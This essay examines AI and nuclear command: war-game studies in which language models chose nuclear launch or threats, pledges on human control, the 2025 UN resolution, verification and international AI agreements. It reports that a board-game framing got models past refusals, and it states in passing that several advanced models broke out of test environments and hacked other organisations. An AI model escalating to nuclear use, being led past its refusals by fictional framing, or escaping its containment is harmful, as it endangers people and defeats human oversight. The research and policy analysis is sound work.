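Two studies from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 again and got very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention casualties. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition, even when it was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, launched 90 per cent of the time when it was losing and never otherwise.

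*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on separate multiple-choice questions, with no game to win. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has also worked on military decision software. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers but threatened it much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

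The tests used different settings and prompts, so the comparison is not exact. But if a model launches nuclear weapons almost every time in one test and almost never in another, neither rate can measure its general tendency to start a nuclear war.

This gives considerable support to the objection that the rules of these games invite escalation. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move. In Payne's game, a side that conceded while its opponent advanced would lose ground, and a threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Escalating was therefore often good strategy. But the rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour. Under the same rules, GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model, while Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

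Small changes to a prompt also affect how models behave. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English and left the rest of the English prompt unchanged, its launch rate when it was already winning fell from 93 to 37 per cent. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model, Mistral 7B, to repeat part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera's team. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

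Ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, and prompts can also have the opposite effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or use 8 percentage points more often. GPT-5.2 and GLM did so about 4 points more often, and no model became significantly more cautious. Officials in a real crisis would probably include similar language in their prompts.

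The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates in the game are therefore weak evidence of what the models would recommend to someone who asked in earnest. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models still escalated. But they named the nations after colours, and a prompt about Purple threatening Red does not read much like a real crisis. Real staff work also includes many exercises and hypothetical cases, so an officer could use a fictional framing and get past a model's refusal without meaning to.

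### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Both points are fair, but if officials ask models for advice, their superiors need to know how the models behave.

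Militaries already use commercial language models. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model recent reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model's list includes a nuclear threat, the officer can delete it, but might also leave it in as the extreme option, which would make the next most aggressive one look moderate.

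Inconsistent advice is another problem. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An official who wants that recommendation can stop asking once it appears and show it to a superior.

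The rate of nuclear threats or use also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. An analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might overestimate the danger, or might get an accurate estimate, since North Korea does make nuclear threats. The study could not distinguish between these possibilities.

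Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts are rarely published. This guess is plausible and fits the pattern of frequent threats and very little nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found.

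### A more informative experiment

None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes what a person decides. To find out, researchers could put teams of officers and officials through the same crisis and randomly assign them no AI adviser, an ordinary one, or one instructed to set out ways to de-escalate. Each team would record a provisional decision before seeing any advice. Half the teams would face a deadline, with the briefing otherwise unchanged. Restraint would need a realistic chance of success, and accidents should be able to weaken a move as well as strengthen it. Researchers should also test the complete system staff would use, since its instructions, documents and tools could make a model behave differently.

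Such an experiment would be expensive. If 10 per cent of teams made a nuclear threat without an adviser and 20 per cent did so with one, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. Testing individuals would be cheaper, but it would leave out the arguments in which team members might catch bad advice. Companies have already released newer models than those in these experiments, and will probably keep releasing them faster than anyone can recruit 600 teams of experts. A military that wants an AI adviser may therefore have to settle for smaller trials and repeat them with every new version.

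## Pledges to keep nuclear launch decisions human

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India. None of these pledges is legally binding, and most cover only the final decision. A leader who ordered a launch because an AI model had misread a satellite image would not break most of these pledges.

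### What the five governments promised

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the oldest joint pledge in 2022, in a paper submitted to that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The most useful word is "informing", which extends the promise to warning and advice, but "critical" weakens the pledge because each government judges for itself which actions qualify.

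The United States promoted this wording inconsistently. It included the wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but left it out of the revised version that November. The wording reappeared in the Seoul summit's blueprint of September 2024, which China did not endorse.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the phrase. The two presidents did not sign an agreement, so the promise rests on the summaries of the meeting that each government published. It is narrower than the Western pledge because it does not cover the information a president would use to make that decision.

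Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, stated India's position in the General Assembly's First Committee, saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) dates the statement to 19 October 2026. According to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*, Tewari also said India was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. He did not offer a similar legal commitment to keep the decision with humans.

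Russia thinks such pledges are premature. Its delegate said in October 2025 that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any declaration would be speculative and open to different readings (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia wants nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but it could define them itself and make a pledge on that basis.

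Pakistan warned in October 2026 that AI could make difficult problems worse without human control, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The warning was about military AI in general. Armies already use such AI to identify targets. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise who will decide whether to use them.

The pledges were easy for these governments to make, because a leader who let software order a launch would give up the most important power of the office. That is also a good reason to believe them. They would be harder to make for a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

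### Whether Trump and Xi have reaffirmed the 2024 understanding

The Trump administration has kept the Western pledge, the broader of the two American promises. On 31 October 2025 France, speaking also for the United States and the United Kingdom, told the First Committee that all three reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). The statement repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly.

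The status of the understanding with China is less clear. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

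Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

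Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action, but people can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. A television interview with a treasury secretary is also weak evidence of what two presidents agreed. Trump and Xi have said things consistent with the 2024 understanding but have not clearly reaffirmed it, which they could do in a single joint sentence.

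### The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, although the resolution is only a recommendation. In the second, it urges nuclear-armed governments to publish policies confirming this and stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they implement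 those policies. The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Mexico assured delegates that the resolution created no new process and had no budgetary cost.

The nine opponents were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) states that all nuclear weapons states either abstained or voted against. By that account, China abstained, and so did Pakistan if RSIS counts it as a nuclear weapons state, which the NPT does not. About 69 per cent of the votes cast, counting abstentions, were in favour, compared with 93 per cent for the resolution on autonomous weapons the same day.

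### Why three governments opposed a text close to their own pledge

The United States, the United Kingdom and France said they voted no because the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, they repeated their own promise of human control.

The complaint is partly fair, because the preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it might make warning systems more reliable, the benefit that interests armed forces most. Other governments had the same concern but did not vote no. Australia, a close American ally, wanted more balance and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India,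 which also abstained, said AI could improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

The wording of the two texts suggests other reasons, although the three governments did not give them. Their pledge covers "actions critical to" a decision, whereas the resolution covers whole systems of command, control and communications. The Assembly also wants nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and report on them. It says four times that these measures apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Nuclear-armed governments have long resisted the Assembly's advice on how to run their arsenals.

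The United States also objects to the UN as the forum. It voted against the wider resolution on military AI and said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". France and the United Kingdom neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so they seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the discussion does not single out nuclear command.

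Opponents also resisted any follow-up. Reaching Critical Will records that the Assembly voted separately on the fourth paragraph, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda. Eight states voted against it and 44 abstained. Egypt complained that Mexico had already made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, and that they had refused to support it anyway.

RSIS argues that the resolution still created an important platform for dialogue. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more reserved, describing the resolution as a cautious move limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A year later, ORF's view looks more accurate. Governments returned to the subject in the First Committee in October 2026, when India made its statement and the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence"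 in the military domain. But by early December there was no public report of a successor resolution.

### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, allows only five states to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) and obliges them to pursue disarmament negotiations. Its members normally review it every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in May without one, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one. NPT members therefore have no agreed position on AI in nuclear command, and the 2022 pledge still covers only three governments.

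The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans these weapons completely for the states that join it. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Twenty-six countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty also attended, as did 46 observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

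The parties' call has no legal force for those nine. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and India say that the treaty does not change their obligations. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing gives her argument some support, but helping the victims of past tests is much easier for a government than changing how it runs its arsenal.

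### A human decision based on a machine's information

The table compares how much of the chain of nuclear command each commitment covers.

| Commitment | Information leaders receive | Decision to launch | Sending the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Largely | Yes | Yes |
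| India, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 (Bessent's version) | No | Only by implication | No |
| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Yes, including early warning | Yes | Yes |

Only the United States, the United Kingdom and France have promised anything about the information used in launch decisions, and even their promise is open to wide interpretation. For example, a warning satellite might detect 10,000 hot spots in a day, nearly all of them forest fires, gas flares and factories. Software discards 9,990 and shows the other ten to an officer. She decides how to assess those ten but has no control over the rest. Her government could still say that a human was involved in every critical action if it had not classed the filtering as critical.

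Combining evidence can hide just as much, because it can conceal disagreement between sources. In 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected false warnings because they could check individual sensors and see that these showed nothing. If software had merged the satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into a single assessment that an attack was "highly likely", a president would not have known that the radar showed nothing. The president would still have made the decision, so the process would have fully complied with the 2024 understanding.

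For humans to control the information behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself, officers would need to see what each sensor reported before software combined the reports. At least one source of confirmation should not depend on the same model as the others. Officers would also have to keep practising without the software, because after ten years of reading only its summaries, most might no longer be able to interpret a raw radar track.

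The pledges do not rule out using AI to inform launch decisions. A program that showed a commander which sensors disagreed would probably increase human control. But control also depends on whether people can check the data behind an AI summary in the few minutes they have. None of the pledges addresses decision time, so under them a president with three minutes to decide counts as being in control.

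The pledges also do not specify which human must decide. A bunker crew like Perimeter's would satisfy most of them, even if its only information came from automated sensors. Switzerland made a related criticism of the General Assembly's resolution, saying that it did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons.

### Why software is hard to verify

Early-warning software, like the software in a drone, is hard to verify. Inspectors cannot count it as they count missile silos, and an engineer can replace it after the inspection.

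No government would willingly show a rival the code of its warning system, because the code would reveal what the sensors can detect and how to deceive them. Inspectors who saw the code could not be sure that the same code was running elsewhere. If it included a neural network, they would have to rely on tests, because they could not work out the network's behaviour from the millions of numbers inside it.

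Cryptography could solve a small part of the verification problem. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A government could deposit the hash of its approved software with its rival and let inspectors confirm later that the installed copy still matched. The rival would learn that nobody had changed that copy, but not what the software did or whether another system was running elsewhere.

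Verifying that a launch requires people may be easier than verifying that it involves no AI. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which two officers had to turn keys at the same time, and could examine the wiring to confirm that no computer could bypass the keys. These checks would provide useful evidence about the final step of a launch, but none about the warning that led to the order.

### What the end of New START removed

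New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not cover software. It allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required the two countries to exchange data every six months and notify each other when weapons moved or changed status. It also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

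Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The expiry ended the legal limits, the protection for satellites, and the commission in which American and Russian officials met to settle technical disputes. That commission would have been a natural place to discuss AI in warning systems.

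A replacement looks distant. In 2025, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament for the first time called for talks among the three countries with the most nuclear weapons, according to Adnkronos' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The United States told the First Committee that year that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control. China has long refused three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In October 2026, China and Russia voted against the latest version of Japan's resolution, and the United States abstained.

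### Testing, shared data, hotlines and time

Governments could still do several useful things without a treaty or access to one another's code.

One option would be for countries to agree on minimum tests for any software that processes a warning of attack. Before every update, each country could run the new version on its recorded false alarms and reject it if it reported an attack. Countries could also exchange old recordings, which would give engineers more of the rare examples they lack. Armed forces would worry about revealing what their sensors can detect, but recordings from satellites that stopped working decades ago would reveal much less.

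Sharing live data is more ambitious, though it has happened once. In late 1999 the United States and Russia feared that the year-2000 date bug might disrupt their warning computers. Russian officers went to Colorado and spent the New Year period watching missile-warning data with American officers, so that a computer fault would not look like an attack. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging such data, but it never opened. The episode shows that rivals can cooperate on a software danger they both fear, but that they can quickly lose interest once the danger has passed.

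Hotlines let a government ask what is happening before it reacts. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow already requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments could declare that this includes a serious AI failure in their warning systems. Neither has an equivalent agreement with China, although the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could perhaps carry such warnings. Hotlines work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

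Giving leaders more time to decide would probably help most, because it would make every kind of warning error less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it. Since 1998, India has sponsored an annual UN General Assembly resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. In 2025 the Assembly adopted it by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, after the United States, the United Kingdom and France asked for a vote.

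Opponents of lower alert levels argue that in a crisis both sides would race to return their missiles to high alert, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. This danger is real for missiles in silos but much smaller for a country whose submarines could retaliate anyway. Lower alert levels would also be far easier to verify than software, because inspectors can confirm that a warhead is stored away from its missile. If a computer wrongly reported an attack, the crew would need hours to mount the warhead on the missile.

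## General AI agreements and their exclusion of military use

The nuclear pledges and the Geneva talks deal with particular military uses of AI. Governments have also made broader agreements on AI, some of them legally binding. The main ones explicitly exclude defence, though they could have covered armies along with hospitals, banks and police forces.

### Exclusions in three agreements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts systems that companies sell, or anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is a defence ministry or a private contractor.

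The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to an army and to civilian customers has to make it comply with the Act, but the army can still use it for military purposes without following the Act. Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, even a system sold for law enforcement leaves the Act's scope when it is put to military use.

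The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States and Israel signed that day. Article 3 excludes national defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). Ratifying the convention would therefore not have restricted either country's use of Maven or Lavender in war.

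The same article's wording on national security is more cautious. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. The European Commission (2025) notes that such activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) explains that the exemption applies whatever type of organisation carries out the work. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the convention was so broad and had so many caveats that it was seriously questionable whether anyone could enforce it effectively.

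The UN's exclusion of military use covers research as well as rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and summarise existing research in an annual report. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) states that the activities of the panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain".

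This limit became stricter during the negotiations. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. The next draft stated that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes, and the final version extended the limit to all the work of the panel and the dialogue.

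In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it can study a criminal group that uses AI to attack a power grid but not an army that does the same.

The UN's work on military AI has the opposite gap, because the 2024 General Assembly resolution that began it, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, does not cover civilian AI. A language model such as Claude, which companies use to write software and American forces used in Iran, therefore belongs to two separate discussions. Neither covers everything from its training by a company to its use in a war.

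### Why governments leave defence out

The EU excluded military AI from its AI Act partly because its founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also cites the special character of European defence policy, and treats public international law, which includes the law of armed conflict, as the better framework for military AI. The Council of Europe had less choice, because its 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work.

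The UN resolution gives no reason for excluding military use. Governments already had separate forums for military AI, and some would probably have opposed a panel that could examine their armed forces. If the exclusion was meant to win American support, it did not succeed. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

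International humanitarian law should determine whom a soldier may attack, and a law written for products on the European market would do this badly. But humanitarian law contains few engineering requirements. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and their designers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Such logs could have helped investigators in Minab or Zaporizhzhia. EU member states could put the same requirements into their defence contracts without changing the Act or waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

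### Face recognition in police and military hands

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) limits police use of software that compares the faces of people passing city cameras with a list of wanted people. Police may use it live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. National law must allow it, and except in urgent cases the police need permission in advance from a judge or an independent authority. The rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later than the Act's bans, generally require two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

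If a member state's army uses the same cameras and software to look for enemy commanders in a town it has captured, none of those rules applies. The law of armed conflict and human rights law do apply, but neither specifies how many people have to confirm a match. A mistaken match might then lead to an air strike on the wrong man's house, rather than a wrongful arrest by the police.

The boundary is less clear when police work concerns national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security and public security are hard to tell apart, and that other laws may limit the exception. A government that scans faces at a railway station after a bomb threat could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

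### The Paris Call of 9 November

AI summits have also mostly kept to civilian subjects. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says that it covers only civil uses, like the statements of earlier summits. By late 2026 governments were more worried about the most advanced models, several of which had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organisations.

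On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and technology companies to launch the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six states that signed at the start (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

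ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders test them, and have a way to shut them down. The tests should focus especially on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. Signatories are also to publish non-sensitive results in a common format and warn one another of serious incidents. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including across borders.

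These measures are sensible but voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would not work without regulators to follow up.

Public accounts of the Call do not mention armed forces. Testing a model for nuclear misuse presumably means checking whether it would help someone build a weapon, not examining how a government uses AI in its own nuclear command. The promise about shutting models down would also be awkward to apply to American military systems, because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars suppliers from being able to disable them. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, so it could hardly keep that promise and comply with the memorandum if the Call covered its military work.

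General AI agreements might benefit armies indirectly. If outside testers find that a model gives unreliable answers under pressure, a defence ministry that buys it can read the results. But the testers would not have tested the version that the ministry runs on a classified network, with its own instructions and data.

### The Secretary-General's call of 23 November

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". His closing statement was more modest, calling on member states to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety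 Framework*.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the plan in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Governments would agree on common terms, make their model tests comparable, share information about serious incidents and near misses, and help one another build the capacity to assess AI. Countries would still make their own rules. Gill said the risks also come from ordinary models that people deploy without safeguards, which gives countries without AI laboratories a reason to take part. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he cited figures showing that rich countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have only six.

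The organisers of the Bridgetown meeting had not planned to negotiate a treaty, and none was signed. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help poorer countries, but the declaration names no donors. It was still unclear which governments would join, and there was no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan, starting with the next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

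The summit's discussions left out military AI. Guterres still warned there that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He evidently sees military AI as connected to the summit's subject, but the proposed framework would not restrict either country's armed forces.

### What an atomic energy agency for AI would copy

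In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one possible model. The idea returned in a milder form on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the institution would also convene governments when AI systems passed certain capability thresholds, which the call does not define.

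The IAEA's inspectors work much like auditors. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce and very difficult to make. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors then weigh the material, measure its radiation, put seals on containers and install cameras. Their basic calculation is simple:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − stock found

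If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Even this system has gaps. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also depend on the seals and cameras. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991. The agency then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but it has them only in countries that accept an additional agreement.

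Advanced chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. If training a leading model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, the job needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With 100 chips, it would take 79 years. Very few factories can make such chips, and a data centre that holds tens of thousands of them is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town. Governments could declare these sites, and inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records.

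| | Nuclear material | Largest AI models | Software for small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | None |
| What inspectors could measure | Kilograms and enrichment | Chips and electricity use | Almost nothing |
| Sites to declare | Reactors, enrichment plants, stores | Large data centres | Any workshop |
| Copying the finished product | Impossible | Easy | Easy |

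The similarity to nuclear material ends once training is finished. A model is a file, and a thief or a careless employee can copy even a very large one onto a portable disk. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any threshold would need constant revision. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment, but a chip that trains a medical model looks exactly like one that trains a targeting model.

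An agency that inspects large data centres might learn something about the language models that advise commanders. It would miss small drones such as the V2U, because they use cheap commercial computers and software that takes little time to train.

### Whether the comparison helps

Supporters of the comparison can point to the bargain that made nuclear inspections acceptable. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with nuclear power and medicine, and inspections reassured their neighbours. An AI agency could likewise offer computing power and testing expertise to countries that opened their data centres. Many governments would want this help, given the shortage of incident teams that Gill described. The few states that control chip production could also cut off a country that expelled the inspectors. This argument holds as long as the most capable models need huge numbers of chips.

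The comparison is weak mainly because nuclear inspectors check a promise that already exists. Most countries have promised by treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, so missing plutonium may be evidence of a violation. No comparable treaty limits the size of the AI models a country may train or their use by its army. An inspector who found 30,000 undeclared chips would have found only a breach of the duty to declare them. Governments would first have to decide what to forbid, and they have not managed to do that for military AI in Geneva.

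The politics are also unfavourable. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). In September technology ministers and officials from the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed American guidelines that advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Canada, Germany and Australia backed the Finnish and Norwegian call the same month. They may see no contradiction between the two positions, since a body that verifies standards need not be a regulator, but they have not committed to building a verification body.

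An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would have the same gap in military oversight. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their military programmes to it, and they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. On the same terms, an AI agency could visit a commercial data centre in Virginia or Guizhou but would have no right to enter a classified one, where the Pentagon or the Chinese army might be adapting the same model for military use.
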